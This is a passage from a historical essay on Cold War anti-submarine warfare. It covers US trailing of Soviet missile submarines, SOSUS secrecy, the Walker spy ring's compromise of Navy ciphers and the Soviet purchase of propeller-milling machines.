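Smithsonian magazine's *Run Silent, Run Deep* describes how one of these submarines, Batfish, had orders to follow a Soviet missile submarine undetected through an entire patrol. Its captain, Thomas Evans, recalled in an interview republished in the U.S. Naval Institute's *ten years ago this would have gotten someone into trouble* (2009) that they left Charleston on 2 March 1978. Batfish set up a patrol zone in the Norwegian Sea, about 200 miles north of the Arctic Circle, and its crew detected a Yankee on 17 March.

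They then trailed it for 44 days without a break, according to an account on the website of the Submarine Force Museum. In that time the Yankee covered 8,870 nautical miles at an average of 8.4 knots. It spent 19 days on alert, much of that time about 1,600 nautical miles from the American coast, little more than the range of its missiles. The Soviet crew made the pursuit easier by using active sonar often. They also kept to a rigid timetable for turning to check their baffles and for coming up to periscope depth, which they did twice a day.

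No American submarine had trailed a Yankee for that long before, so the case is not typical. When Cote wrote in 2000, the Navy had recently declassified two reports of trails, this one and a 1972 report about an Echo-class submarine in the Pacific.

When an American submarine lost the Soviet submarine it was following, SOSUS operators and patrol aircraft could often find the target again and hand the contact back. According to *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2015), American submarines collided with the Soviet submarines they were following at least three times in 1970 alone.

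Long and Green argue that civilian experts badly underrated these operations. Richard Garwin, a physicist who advised the US government, thought it inconceivable that a navy could secretly trail a whole fleet for long. The patrol reports prove that the Americans could trail individual submarines, but they do not settle whether the Americans could trail a whole fleet. Long and Green's account of trailing relies heavily on Cote. In a largely admiring review in *Article Review 41*, Ross (2015) warned that critics would object to how often Long and Green used words such as "likely" and "could have".

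### The library of sounds

American submarines also recorded the noise of the Soviet vessels they followed, and the Navy built a library of the vessels' signatures, the mixtures of tonals and broadband noise that distinguished each class and each vessel. Computers of the time could process only a limited number of frequencies, so operators had to know beforehand which ones to watch.

With the first Soviet nuclear submarines, the most useful clue was the ratio between a turbine tonal and the blade-rate tonal. Suppose that a turbine turns 50 times a second, that gears slow this by a factor of 15, and that the propeller has five blades. The blade-rate tonal is then

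50 ÷ 15 × 5 ≈ 16.7 hertz

or one-third of the turbine's 50 hertz. If the submarine slows down, both tones fall together and the ratio stays at three. A class with different gears or a different number of blades would usually have a different ratio.

The library also recorded how loud each submarine was, which the Navy needed to know to plan its barriers. If a submarine is 3 decibels quieter than expected and its sound spreads as a cylinder, the detection range halves, and the line in the earlier example needs twenty submarines instead of ten. To check its predictions, the Navy held an annual exercise called Big Daddy, in which American attack submarines hunted one another.

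### Keeping the network's reach secret

The engineers behind SOSUS understood from the beginning that quieter submarines could make it largely useless. In the early and mid-1960s, the Navy tried an alternative, Project Artemis, which was meant to search whole oceans with active sonar. Engineers struggled to build a powerful enough sound source, and echoes from the seabed and other objects confused the results. The Navy abandoned the project and still depended on the noise that Soviet submarines made.

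The Navy had hidden the network from the start. According to the IUSS-CAESAR Alumni Association, it adopted the unclassified name CAESAR in 1952 to cover the manufacture and installation of the equipment, and in 1954 it set up a course for operators under the name "Green Door". The network's existence did not remain secret, and Cote takes his figure of 22 installations from the record of a 1974 Senate hearing. But the Navy continued to protect the arrays' exact positions and how well they worked.

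Using the SOSUS network could reveal what its arrays could hear. If an aircraft flew straight to a Soviet submarine in an empty ocean and started searching with active sonar, the submarine's captain would know that someone had told the aircrew where to look. After enough such reports, Soviet analysts might have worked out the network's capabilities. American forces therefore used only passive methods when they followed up a SOSUS contact on a Soviet submarine. They did much of their training on friendly or neutral vessels. Diesel trawlers were popular targets because they sounded much like snorkelling submarines. Cote compares these precautions with the way the Allies disguised their use of decoded German messages in the Second World War.

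The Navy may have relaxed these rules during the Cuban missile crisis. According to a Naval Submarine League article, patrol aircraft used SOSUS data to find Soviet submarines and then broadcast the submarines' exact positions without encryption, and the Soviet crews heard the messages. Cote's account of the crisis gives SOSUS a smaller role. If the broadcasts took place, the crews learned from them that the Americans had found their submarines, but not how.

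Officials were careful in public as well. In 1964 Rear Admiral E. B. Hooper, who directed the Navy's anti-submarine research, told a House subcommittee that the United States had a good capability against submarines. Congressman Robert Sikes objected that America's own Polaris missile submarines would then be in danger. Hooper replied that the situation was "not symmetrical" and that geography favoured the United States, and the discussion then went off the record.

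This secrecy limited the fleet's use of SOSUS. The network had first won support as a way to warn national leaders that Soviet submarines were approaching, and intelligence staff treated its data like any other secret source. They were reluctant to share it with the ships and aircraft that had to find the submarines. According to Cote, SOSUS became much more useful to the fleet only in the 1980s, after the operating forces had gained more control over it.

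American officials were less discreet about their intentions. The Center for Naval Analyses' *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security, 1970 to 1985* (1986) reviewed official statements and concluded that a reasonable reader would have inferred from them that Soviet missile submarines were targets. Soviet leaders could therefore have known that the Americans meant to hunt these submarines, but not how well they could do it.

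### When it pays to reveal a secret

In *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, Green and Long (2017) use the term *clandestine capability* for one that may stop working once an enemy learns about it, because the enemy can remove the weakness it exploits. A tank, by contrast, still works after an enemy has learned about it. Green and Long point out that clandestine capabilities create a dilemma for governments. A capability that nobody knows about cannot deter anyone. If a government merely announces it, the adversary may not believe the claim, and if the government offers proof, the adversary may find a way to counter it.

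They propose that a government should hide a capability that it cannot replace and that the adversary could counter cheaply. Their example is Canopy Wing, an alleged American programme of the early 1980s to disrupt Soviet military communications, known from East German intelligence sources. A government can reveal a capability that it could replace if the adversary would be slow to react. In 1983, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet air defence messages to show that Moscow was lying. The United States had other ways of listening, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their communications.

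*Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long 2020) developed this into a theory of how states behave during long peacetime rivalries, using American anti-submarine warfare as the case study. Green and Long write that most earlier writers had seen little reason for a state to reveal secret capabilities. They think a long rivalry can provide one, because a state may gain politically from its strength for years without fighting a war. Jensen, in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, looks at the same choice during crises, when a state might reveal a secret capability either to avoid using force or to make up for weakness on the battlefield.

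The United States had two reasons to hide its lead in submarine detection in the 1960s and 1970s. After Artemis, the Navy had no substitute for long-range passive listening, and the Soviets could counter such listening with fairly ordinary engineering. The Navy announced its plan to attack Soviet missile submarines in January 1986, according to CIMSEC's *Brad Dismukes on the Soviet Navy and Attacking Ballistic Missile Nuclear Submarines*. By then the Soviets had moved most of these submarines to bastions near home and were bringing the much quieter Akula into service, so the Navy had less to lose by speaking openly.

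The theory is harder to apply in advance, because a government has to predict how its rival would respond. American experts expected Soviet submarines to become quiet much sooner than they did. The delay may show that the secrecy worked, or the Soviet Navy may have been so slow to respond that the secrecy mattered less than the Americans thought. Green and Long credit the secrecy in their 2017 article, where they write that the Soviets improved their submarines after a spy ring had exposed the American capability. Other writers dispute how much of the improvement the spies explain.

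In *Article Review 145*, a mostly favourable review, Holmes (2020) objects that Green and Long confuse a capability with the equipment behind it. A government can show that it has a capability while hiding the technical details, so it does not have to choose between concealing and revealing. Green and Long had made a similar point in 2017, when they described how the United States let the Soviets learn in the 1980s that its stealth aircraft worked, while apparently feeding them false information about how they worked.

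Holmes also argues that forces perform badly with equipment they never practise with under realistic conditions. This criticism fits SOSUS quite well, since aircraft crews had to practise on trawlers and intelligence staff withheld data from them. It applies less to trailing, which gave American submarine crews regular practice against real Soviet submarines. Holmes also wanted Green and Long to say more about what the United States should hide or reveal now that Russia, China and North Korea are all working on missile submarines.

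David Allison and Stephen Herzog responded to the article in an exchange with Green and Long, *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks* (2020).

### The quiet submarines that did not arrive

American planners had expected a serious Soviet quieting programme since the early 1960s. A Navy-wide review in the middle of the decade eased their worries about the near future but not about later years. The next generation of Soviet nuclear submarines, the Yankee, Victor and Charlie classes, began to appear in 1968 and was still easy to hear. By some measures, the American lead had grown by the early 1970s, because the Navy kept improving its sonar and its own submarines to prepare for quieter Soviet boats that had not yet appeared.

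The experts next made a forecast about the Delta class of missile submarines. Gerald Cann, a senior Navy research official, later told Congress that he and his colleagues had "staked our reputations" on the Delta being much quieter when it went to sea in 1976. "They did not do it and we lost a lot of credibility," he said. Cote dates the first Deltas to 1973, so Cann was probably referring to a later version. Two years after that forecast failed, the Soviet Navy deployed the Victor III, which was quieter than the Americans expected.

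Soviet designers were evidently willing to take on difficult engineering to gain speed and depth, but they did not yet make the same effort to reduce noise, so the delay was not due to a general lack of ambition. In 1970 the Alfa surprised the US Navy. This attack submarine had a titanium hull, could travel at about 45 knots and could dive to at least 2,000 feet. Nothing in the American fleet was as fast, and the Navy began improving its torpedoes to catch it.

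One possible reason Soviet submarines remained loud is that Moscow gave priority to land-based nuclear missiles. Cote thinks this particularly affected spending on missile submarines. That would help explain why the Yankees and Deltas stayed loud, but it less obviously explains why attack submarines such as the Victor did too.

Another is that the Soviet Navy did not control its shipyards, which belonged to separate and powerful ministries. Quieting requires a navy to be strict with its suppliers, as the Americans had found with Gurnard, the first Sturgeon-class submarine from the Mare Island yard in California. Gurnard's design was sound, but the submarine was surprisingly noisy because of many small defects in equipment that the yard had not checked carefully enough. The remedy was tough and expensive quality control, which a Soviet admiral would have had more trouble imposing on a yard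 run by another ministry.

The Soviets may also not have realised how far away the Americans could hear them. They knew something about the arrays. In the Russian history that Rule quotes, captains slow down near the hydrophones, change course to check for pursuers and hide beside noisy merchant ships. But the Yankee submarines left on patrol on a strict schedule, which the Russian writers give as one reason the Americans tracked them so effectively in the 1970s. These regular departures and the frequent use of active sonar suggest that the Soviet Navy did not understand how closely the Americans were following its submarines.

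The Soviet Navy seems to have become more concerned by the middle of the decade. In December 1975 the *Boston Globe* reported that Moscow had moved some of its best attack submarines from the Mediterranean to the western Atlantic, perhaps to protect missile submarines there. The Russian history describes several joint patrols on which Victors escorted Yankees. The Victors were noisier and revealed the Yankees' positions, so the Soviet Navy gave up close escort. Soviet leaders may also have learned more about the danger from Walker than their captains' habits suggest.

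## The Walker spy ring and what it told Moscow, 1967–1985

In October 1967, John Walker was a watch officer at the Norfolk headquarters of the Atlantic Fleet's submarine force, where hundreds of secret messages crossed his desk. He was a 30-year-old chief warrant officer who had run the radio room of a missile submarine. A bar he had opened in South Carolina had left him short of money. According to Naval History Magazine's *The Navy's Biggest Betrayal* (2010), he photocopied a document at work, drove to Washington the next day, walked into the Soviet Embassy and asked for someone from security.

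Boris Solomatin ran the Soviet embassy's KGB station. He had good reason to suspect a trap, since the FBI watched the building constantly. But one of Walker's papers was the next month's key list for an American cipher machine, the KL-47. The list's format matched papers that another spy had supplied from the National Security Agency (NSA), which was responsible for the security of American ciphers. Solomatin talked to Walker alone for two hours and gave him a few thousand dollars, and KGB staff then smuggled him out by car. In Crime Library's *Boris Solomatin Interview*, Solomatin told the writer Pete Earley that he knew of no intelligence service that had given cipher material to a double agent, because the risk was too great.

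This visit probably took place in October 1967, the date given by Walker, Solomatin and Oleg Kalugin, the KGB officer who first managed the case. *Decade of the Spy*, a chapter of an official American history of counterintelligence, puts it in late 1968, but the three men had little reason to agree on a false date.

### Four men with different access

After a second meeting a few weeks later, Walker did not see a KGB officer again for ten years. He used dead drops, hiding places around Washington where he left film and collected cash and instructions. The KGB wanted only two exchanges a year, but these became harder when the Navy posted him to California and then to a supply ship, the Niagara Falls. For one drop in 1972, he flew home from Vietnam and rejoined the ship in Hong Kong.

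Walker retired from the Navy in 1976 and needed someone who still had access to secrets. He had already chosen Jerry Whitworth, a friend and fellow radioman. *Decade of the Spy* places the recruitment in a San Diego restaurant in 1974 and says Walker first told Whitworth the buyers were criminals. Whitworth later learned that they were the KGB. He took over Walker's old post on the Niagara Falls, then worked at the naval communications centre at Alameda in California and on the aircraft carrier Enterprise. Two to four times a year he gave Walker 25 to 50 rolls of film covering messages, key lists and equipment for several cipher systems, including the KW-7, which the whole American military used. At Alameda he took the photographs in a parked van that the KGB had paid for.

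At a meeting in Casablanca in 1977, Walker's KGB contact criticised him for recruiting Whitworth. Walker promised to recruit nobody else, but he then recruited two relatives and tried to recruit a third, his daughter Laura, who was in the Army.

John Walker's older brother Arthur, a retired lieutenant commander, had taught anti-submarine warfare at an Atlantic Fleet school in the early 1970s. That background alarmed people when the case became public, but investigators linked him to only two classified documents, a repair manual for command ships and a set of breakdown reports on landing craft. He took them from a defence contractor in 1981 and 1982, and John paid him $12,000 for them.

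Walker's son Michael joined the Navy in December 1982 and worked in the administration office of the aircraft carrier Nimitz. He copied more than 1,500 documents, including lists of possible targets and material on weapons and the control of nuclear weapons, and received $1,000. His father made more than a million dollars from the KGB.

### How the FBI found out

Barbara Walker learned of her husband's spying within a year of his visit to the embassy, when she found classified papers in a grocery bag. He admitted it and took her along to a dead drop, perhaps to make her an accomplice. They later divorced, and in November 1984, after Laura urged her to speak, she called the FBI in Boston.

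The FBI agent who interviewed Barbara Walker on 29 November 1984 noted that she drank a large glass of vodka while they talked. He decided that she might be acting out of spite and recommended no further action. A month later, a supervisor routinely checking inactive files decided that her account of the dead drops deserved a second look, perhaps because it matched KGB practice, and sent the report to Norfolk. The FBI opened an investigation there in February 1985 and tapped John Walker's telephone.

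On 19 May agents followed Walker to a country road in Maryland, where he left a package of 127 classified documents from the Nimitz. They took the package and arrested him at his motel early on 20 May. Whitworth surrendered on 3 June, and a court later sentenced him to 365 years in prison. Walker pleaded guilty and testified against Whitworth in return for a lighter sentence for Michael, who served about 15 years. Walker died in August 2014 while serving a life sentence.

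The ring was still supplying Moscow throughout the years when the first very quiet Soviet submarines were under construction. Cote's history dates the breaking of the ring to 1981, but this must be a mistake. Michael had not yet enlisted in 1981, Whitworth was still photographing documents in 1983, and the FBI did not hear of Walker until 1984.

### What a key list opens

The designers of a cipher machine assume that an enemy will eventually get hold of one, so they make its security depend on settings that the users change, usually every day. The KL-47 scrambled messages with a row of wired wheels, much like the German Enigma machine of the Second World War. Each wheel swapped every letter for another, and the wheels turned as the operator typed, so the swaps kept changing. The key list told operators how to set the wheels each day.

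Suppose that a machine has seven different wheels, which can go in any order, and that each has 26 starting positions. The number of possible settings is

7! × 26⁷ ≈ 40 trillion

An enemy who has captured the machine but not the key list has to find the right one among these or find a mathematical shortcut. With the list, the enemy can set the wheels and type in the message, as the intended recipient does.

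An expired key list was still valuable to the Soviets, because anyone with a suitable aerial can record enciphered radio traffic and store it until the key for that period arrives. Expired lists were also easier to steal, because the Navy guarded them less closely. The custodian of a KW-7 had 72 hours to destroy each key after it expired, and Walker, and later Whitworth, copied the keys before destroying them.

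The Soviets also needed the cipher machines, or enough information to build copies. The KGB gave Walker a device that could trace the wiring inside the KL-47's wheels. The Soviets may have got a KW-7 from North Korea, which captured the American spy ship Pueblo with one aboard in January 1968. Naval History Magazine cites the historian Mitchell Lerner, who found that within two days of the capture a North Korean aircraft took almost 800 pounds of cargo, presumably from the ship, to Moscow. The evidence that the KW-7 went to the Soviet Union is indirect.

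Solomatin told Earley that the captured machine made no difference, because Walker and Whitworth had supplied technical drawings from which Soviet engineers could build their own. But he cited Earley's book for this, and he said that another KGB directorate handled ciphers. His remark therefore does not independently confirm Earley's account.

A navy that loses a cipher machine can normally secure its messages again by issuing new keys. That failed here because the new keys went to the radio rooms where Walker and Whitworth worked. Smith, a US Navy captain, argues in *Ultra and the Walker Case* (1997) that even replacing the cipher systems worldwide would have been useless, since the two men would have passed on the new ones at once. This slightly overstates the case, because the Soviets received deliveries only twice a year, and a new machine might have shut them out for months while they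 worked out how to copy it. But the Navy would have had to spend an enormous sum on new systems without knowing that it had a spy.

### Controls that could not catch a copyist

Ships on the same network shared a key, and the Navy ran only two basic KW-7 networks, one for the Atlantic and one for the Pacific, so a radioman on a supply ship could compromise messages for much of an ocean. *John Walker and the Fleet Broadcasting System* (Schneier, 2009) reprints the abstract of Army major Laura Heath's thesis on the system that carried operational orders to ships at sea. Heath concluded that far too many people had access to the keys, and that responsibility for security was divided among so many organisations that gaps opened between them.

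Heath also found that the Navy's audits could not have detected illicit copying, even in theory. An auditor could count the key lists in a safe and check the destruction records for the rest. If a custodian photographed a list and then returned it to the safe or burned it on schedule, the count and the records would still be correct.

The Navy relied on screening to keep such people out, and Walker had passed it. He held a top secret cryptographic clearance, and on his first submarine he passed a psychological evaluation for people who worked near nuclear weapons. His performance reports were excellent. He later forged the paperwork to renew his clearance. Heath calls the Navy's background investigations cursory and often late, though a better investigation of Walker in 1965 would have found an ambitious petty officer who had not yet done anything wrong.

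NSA was worried about the keys before it knew of Walker. It had learned that the KGB had set up a department to recruit foreign code clerks, with about twenty people working on North Americans alone. An internal study concluded that the keys were highly vulnerable to theft. NSA also discovered that the Navy was sending six times as much traffic through its machines as was safe, since more messages under one key give codebreakers more to work with. Its engineers started designing an extra circuit board for the KW-7 to fix this. The board would have helped against codebreakers, but it would not have protected messages whose keys Walker had sold.

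Some naval intelligence officers suspected a leak because Soviet spy ships kept turning up at the right time and place to watch American exercises and weapons tests. From the early 1970s, Richard Haver, an experienced analyst of the Soviet Navy, saw signs that the Soviets knew things they should not have known. He privately wondered whether American communications were compromised, but he had no proof. Smith writes that investigators usually blamed careless talk or telltale patterns in the movement of supplies. He compares them with the German naval staff in the Second World War, who blamed spies and radar for their losses while the British were reading their messages. In both cases, the officials who investigated the leaks had a stake in the ciphers being secure.

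NSA decided in 1988 to put more emphasis on two-person control, under which nobody can handle a key alone. The Navy divided its traffic among more networks so that one stolen key would expose less of it, and NSA sped up the introduction of machines that could receive keys electronically. These changes addressed weaknesses that Walker had exploited for years, and none of them depended on technology kept secret from the Soviets.

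### Messages the Soviets could read

Whitworth's trial, Walker's confession and the KGB officers' later accounts all confirm that the ring supplied keys. It is much less certain how many messages the Soviets read and how soon.

The usual figure of more than a million messages comes from Vitaly Yurchenko, a KGB officer who defected to the United States in the summer of 1985 and returned to the Soviet Union that November. He had not worked on the case, but his superiors told him about it after the arrest because they wanted his advice on how the Americans had caught Walker. According to *Decade of the Spy*, he also said that the KGB considered the Walker operation the most important in its history. He was repeating what proud colleagues had told him, and a defector has an interest in bringing important news.

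In 1994 a Russian who said he had run the decoding effort described a much more modest operation, with only 25 people and a low daily output. The two accounts could both be true. A million messages over the operation's seventeen and a half years is about 155 a day, or six for each of the 25 people. A machine with the right key can decipher that many quickly, but translating and interpreting them takes far longer. The Soviets may therefore have deciphered a million messages and understood only a fraction of them.

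Most of the messages were also old by the time the KGB could read them. Walker made a drop every six months, so a key copied just after it expired was on average three months old when the KGB received it. After 1977 he met his contacts in Vienna about once a year, which doubled the delay. Smith thinks the messages therefore had little tactical value. A Soviet admiral could not find an American submarine from a three-month-old position report, though hundreds of such reports could help an analyst learn where American submarines usually went.

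Rear Admiral William Studeman, the Director of Naval Intelligence, took a graver view. In a statement to the court that Solomatin later quoted with satisfaction, he wrote that Walker had created "powerful war-winning implications for the Soviet side". To benefit in this way, the Soviets would have needed current keys during a war. Walker could sometimes obtain them, since the first list he sold was for the following month. He later claimed that the KGB showed no interest in current or future keys and that he had mostly sold old ones for obsolete machines. Few writers believe this, and he had reason to play down what he had done. Naval History Magazine points out that even if he sold future keys at every opportunity, two drops a year would have covered only a couple of months. The Soviets would have needed lucky timing or faster deliveries in a crisis, which would have increased the risk of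 exposing him.

Some American traffic was probably safe, because the Navy's codebreaking and eavesdropping units used separate keys that nobody in the ring had clearance to handle.

Even the KGB officers involved disagreed about how Walker's spying affected the Vietnam War. Kalugin said that North Vietnam benefited from Walker's material, and some Americans suspected that it gave warning of bombing raids. Solomatin, who helped decide what intelligence went to Soviet allies, denied this in the Crime Library interview. He said that the KGB told its allies little, and only in general terms, because a leak would have put Walker at risk. His argument is sensible, but he was talking to an American writer and had an interest in not being blamed for American deaths.

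### Documents on sensors and tactics

Walker photographed operational orders, war plans, technical manuals and intelligence digests, and Whitworth and Michael added thousands more pages. A sonar manual or tactical guide remains useful for years, unlike a position report. Smith believes that this kind of material did the worst damage, because the Soviet Navy learned from it how far behind it was and where the next American weapons and sensors were heading.

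American officials quickly changed their public estimates of the damage. Caspar Weinberger, the Secretary of Defense, at first spoke of "a serious loss". By early June his spokesman said that he now thought it more serious than that, according to *Assessing harm from spying case* (1985), a newspaper report. About a month after Walker's arrest, Admiral James Watkins, the Chief of Naval Operations, said that the Navy had the problem "bounded" and could leave it behind. Weinberger later concluded that the Soviets had made significant gains in naval warfare because of Walker, including access to "weapons and sensor data and naval tactics".

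Each of these men had a reason to overstate or understate the damage. Watkins had to reassure his fleet and its allies. Studeman was writing for a court, and he told it that no sentence could atone for the damage. Weinberger was defending a plea bargain that his Secretary of the Navy, John Lehman, had tried to overturn as too lenient, so he had less reason than Studeman to exaggerate. All of them had seen secret assessments, but their statements are better evidence of what kinds of documents the Soviets received than of what the Soviets did with them.

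In early June 1985 three former senior CIA officials worried most about America's own missile submarines. George Carver thought the Soviets might have learned enough about communications with the submarines to track them "with some precision". Stansfield Turner, an admiral and former CIA director, believed the Soviets could not find the submarines yet but might have gained clues. A submarine had to bring a special antenna close to the surface to receive some messages, and the naval analyst Barry Blechman said the Soviets would benefit from knowing how often it did so and at what depth. He still expected American submarines to be safe until 2000, because knowing their procedures would not be enough to let Soviet sonar hear a very quiet vessel. Blechman and the three officials were guessing from the jobs the suspects had held.

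Solomatin said that Walker's material had helped the KGB over time to understand "how your military actually thinks". By contrast, he said, the names of Russians working for the Americans, which the CIA officer Aldrich Ames had sold to the KGB, could be used only once. Both Solomatin and Walker claimed that Walker's spying had helped to prevent nuclear war by showing Moscow what the Americans really intended.

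Some evidence suggests that Walker's documents did not give Moscow a clear understanding of American plans. In the late 1970s, American naval intelligence gained secret sources close to the Soviet leadership. *The Naval Intelligence Underpinnings of Reagan's Maritime Strategy* (Ford and Rosenberg, 2005) quotes a participant who recalled in an interview that the Soviet view of American wartime strategy turned out to be "about as wrong" as the earlier American view of Soviet strategy. If the documents had made American plans clear, the Soviet view should have been more accurate after ten years. Perhaps the few people allowed to see the documents could not persuade anyone else, or the documents contained more about equipment than about strategy.

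Solomatin complained in the Crime Library interview that nobody in Russia had ever written about the case, and he cited the case as proof that Soviet intelligence had done its job well in a period of national stagnation. Kalugin's memoir, from which he stood to gain, calls it by far the most spectacular case he had handled in the United States. Both men are good sources on how the KGB recruited and protected Walker, but weaker ones on how valuable his material was to the Soviet Navy, which received it.

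### The knowledge of being followed

Walker worked at the headquarters that controlled American submarines in the Atlantic, and he sold its papers to Moscow. He could have told the Soviets that the Americans were following their missile submarines for weeks at a time, which would have been his most important disclosure for the contest between submarines. It is also the hardest loss to document, because few of the papers he sold are public. The claim that they described trailing, or revealed SOSUS's detection range, is based mainly on the job he held.

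The inference is reasonable because, as Beck, Willenson and Horrock (1985) pointed out in *The War Beneath the Seas*, even a routine detail could be revealing. If a message showed that an American ship had followed a certain Soviet submarine on a certain day, Soviet analysts could look up where that submarine had been and work out what the Americans must have been able to hear. A message several months old would be just as useful.

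The behaviour of Soviet crews suggests otherwise. Walker had been selling secrets for more than ten years when Batfish trailed a Yankee in 1978, yet the Yankee's crew behaved predictably, as if nobody had warned them.

The KGB may have chosen not to warn Soviet captains that they were being trailed. Only a handful of its officers knew about Walker, and a sudden change in every captain's habits might have alerted the Americans to the leak. Using the secret to decide what to build was safer, because a new submarine takes years to appear and could have been built for many other reasons. Soviet leaders could therefore have known about the trailing and built quieter submarines without telling their captains. Whether they did so, and whether Walker was the cause of Soviet quieting, is a separate dispute.

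Moscow had other human sources on undersea warfare. In January 1961 British police arrested Harry Houghton and Ethel Gee, who worked at the Royal Navy's underwater weapons establishment at Portland, together with the Soviet intelligence officer who ran them and two accomplices. The Portland ring had been passing naval secrets since the 1950s, so some information about Western submarines and sonar reached Moscow well before Walker began spying.

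Ronald Pelton, a former NSA employee, approached the Soviets in 1980, the year after he filed for bankruptcy and resigned. In two sets of interviews in Vienna, the first lasting about 44 hours, he described what he could remember of the agency's work against the Soviet Union, including Ivy Bells, an operation to tap a Soviet military cable on the seabed. He received $35,000 plus expenses. Yurchenko's information led the FBI to him, and agents arrested him in November 1985. Unlike Walker, who exposed American communications, Pelton exposed a way of listening to Soviet ones. The tap and its loss had little to do with how far away a submarine could be heard, but Pelton's case shows that the Soviets could have learned about American operations from someone other than Walker.

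### Did Walker send the missile submarines home?

By the time the FBI arrested Walker, the Soviet Navy kept most of its modern missile submarines in bastions, mainly in the Barents Sea and the Sea of Okhotsk, where ships, aircraft and attack submarines could protect them. Within weeks of the arrest, Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, a former director of NSA, suggested that Walker's information might have prompted the Soviets to make this retreat and build quieter submarines. Beck and colleagues reported both his suggestion and a reply from other American experts, who insisted that the Soviets had little choice, given how well the Americans could find their submarines.

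That reply explains why a Soviet Navy that knew about American detection would want to withdraw, but not how it came to know. Walker is one possible source. A better test is whether the Soviets had enough reason to withdraw without his information.

From 1973 the Soviet Navy deployed Delta submarines, whose missiles had ranges of 3,500 to 4,500 miles depending on the version. The great-circle distance from the middle of the Barents Sea to Washington is about 3,600 nautical miles. A Delta could therefore threaten many American targets soon after leaving port, and the later versions could threaten more.

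The Delta's longer-range missiles were useful even if nobody was hunting the submarine. A Yankee spent weeks of each patrol crossing the Atlantic and back. A Delta saved most of that time, so the same number of submarines could keep more missiles within range. The dates also make it unlikely that Walker's information prompted the change. New submarine missiles usually take most of a decade to develop, so work on the Delta's missile must have been under way by the time his first film reached Moscow.

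The Deltas generally stayed near home because their missiles had a longer range, not because Walker had exposed American tracking. The Yankees served in the same navy at the same time, under commanders who had the same intelligence. If knowledge of the tracking had driven the retreat, the Yankees should have come home too, since they were the ones being trailed, but they kept patrolling off the American coast into the late 1970s and beyond. Walker might still have influenced how many Deltas the Soviets built, or how much of the fleet they assigned to guard them.

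Soviet military thinking also favored a defensive posture. In 1968 the American analyst Robert Herrick published a study arguing that the Soviet Navy was essentially defensive. He relied largely on open Soviet writings published in the years before Walker's visit to the embassy. According to Ford and Rosenberg, James McConnell and others at the Center for Naval Analyses developed the idea in the 1970s. McConnell and his colleagues concluded that Moscow planned to hold back its missile submarines during a conventional war and the first nuclear exchanges, either for a second strike or as a bargaining chip in negotiations to end the war. Such a reserve has to survive, and the obvious place for it is behind the rest of the fleet.

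Most American admirals resisted this reading, because they expected the Soviets to fight for the Atlantic shipping lanes as Germany had. The secret sources of the late 1970s changed their minds. A national intelligence estimate in 1982 ranked the protection of missile submarines as the Soviet Navy's first task in a war and attacks on shipping as its last. The writings from the 1970s are weaker evidence about Walker's influence than Herrick's, because Walker's material could have affected Soviet thinking by then. Herrick's evidence is early enough to avoid this problem, but it shows a generally defensive outlook, not a plan for bastions.

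Moscow could also have learned of the danger from American officials. In the Center for Naval Analyses review of public statements, *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security*, Perse (1986) notes that until 1965 the United States openly intended to attack Soviet missile submarines in wartime, to limit the damage they could do. It then officially adopted a policy of deterring attack by threatening assured destruction in return. But Perse doubts that the Soviets trusted the change much, because later statements still implied the old intention. In 1977 the Director of Naval Intelligence said that the Soviets wanted to control certain seas in part to protect their missile submarines from Western forces. The government denied any mission to attack these submarines in arms control documents from 1980 to 1982, then dropped the denial.

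Some officials were blunter. In early 1982 Rear Admiral Sumner Shapiro, then head of naval intelligence, explained that the new Typhoon missile submarines could stay in home waters and so avoid the open Atlantic and Pacific, where American forces could more easily find and destroy them. When Moscow announced in 1984 that it was sending Delta submarines into the Atlantic in response to new American missiles in Europe, Lehman said he would invite the Soviets to send all of them.

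Perse inferred Soviet beliefs from American statements, without Soviet documents to confirm them, and most of those statements came after the first Deltas had sailed. Walker could have added proof of what the Navy was able to do, since a secret report of successfully trailing a Soviet submarine is better evidence than a speech to Congress. He may have convinced Soviet leaders that the threat was real and led them to defend the bastions more heavily. But even without him, they had a missile that could be fired from home waters, a strategy that called for keeping it safe, and an adversary that had been talking for years about sinking the submarines that carried it.

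## The sale of propeller-milling machines, 1974–1984

The Soviets knew that the Americans could hear their submarines, but making them quieter required better parts, and a quiet propeller was one of the hardest to make. Between 1974 and 1984, Soviet shipyards bought at least 13 computer-guided propeller-milling machines from French and Japanese companies, all with electronic controls from Norway. The best known came from Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba.

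### The shape of a quiet propeller

If a propeller blade sticks straight out from the hub, its whole length takes the jolt from disturbed water at once. This jolt causes the blade-rate tonal. Designers can soften the jolt with skew, sweeping the blade back like a scimitar so that its root reaches the disturbed water first and its tip last.

Suppose that the disturbed water lies in a thin line running outwards from the hub, and that every part of a blade gets an equal push as it crosses the line. The blades of a seven-bladed propeller are 360 ÷ 7 ≈ 51 degrees apart. If the tip of each blade also trails its root by 51 degrees, it leaves the disturbed water just as the root of the next blade enters. Some part of some blade is then always crossing the line, so the push is constant and the blade-rate tonal disappears. With less skew, the fraction of the jolt that remains is

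sin *x* ÷ *x*, where *x* = number of blades × skew angle ÷ 2

with *x* in radians. A skew of 26 degrees leaves about 63 per cent of the jolt. Since the intensity of the sound depends on the square of the force, that is a reduction of only 4 decibels. A skew of 40 degrees leaves about a quarter of the jolt, a reduction of nearly 12 decibels. No real propeller cancels the tone completely, because the outer part of a blade does most of the work and the disturbed water has a more complicated shape.

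Skew also delays cavitation, because the blade enters the disturbed water gradually and the pressure on it changes less abruptly. Larger blades help too, because a blade with twice the area needs half the average pressure difference between its faces to produce the same thrust.

These benefits depend on accurate manufacture. A small bump near the front edge of a blade speeds up the water flowing over it and lowers the pressure, so cavitation can start there long before it starts elsewhere. The blades also have to match. If one pushes slightly harder than the rest, the shaft gets an extra jolt on every turn, and the propeller produces new tones at multiples of the shaft speed.

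### How to cut one

A foundry casts a propeller slightly too large, and workers then remove the extra metal. Traditionally they ground it off, checking the blade against shaped templates at several distances from the hub and judging the surface in between by eye and touch. Skilled workers could do this well, but it was slow, and making seven blades alike was hard. Skew makes the job harder because the slope of the surface changes all the way from root to tip, the thin edges can bend under the tool, and neighbouring blades may overlap and leave little room to work.

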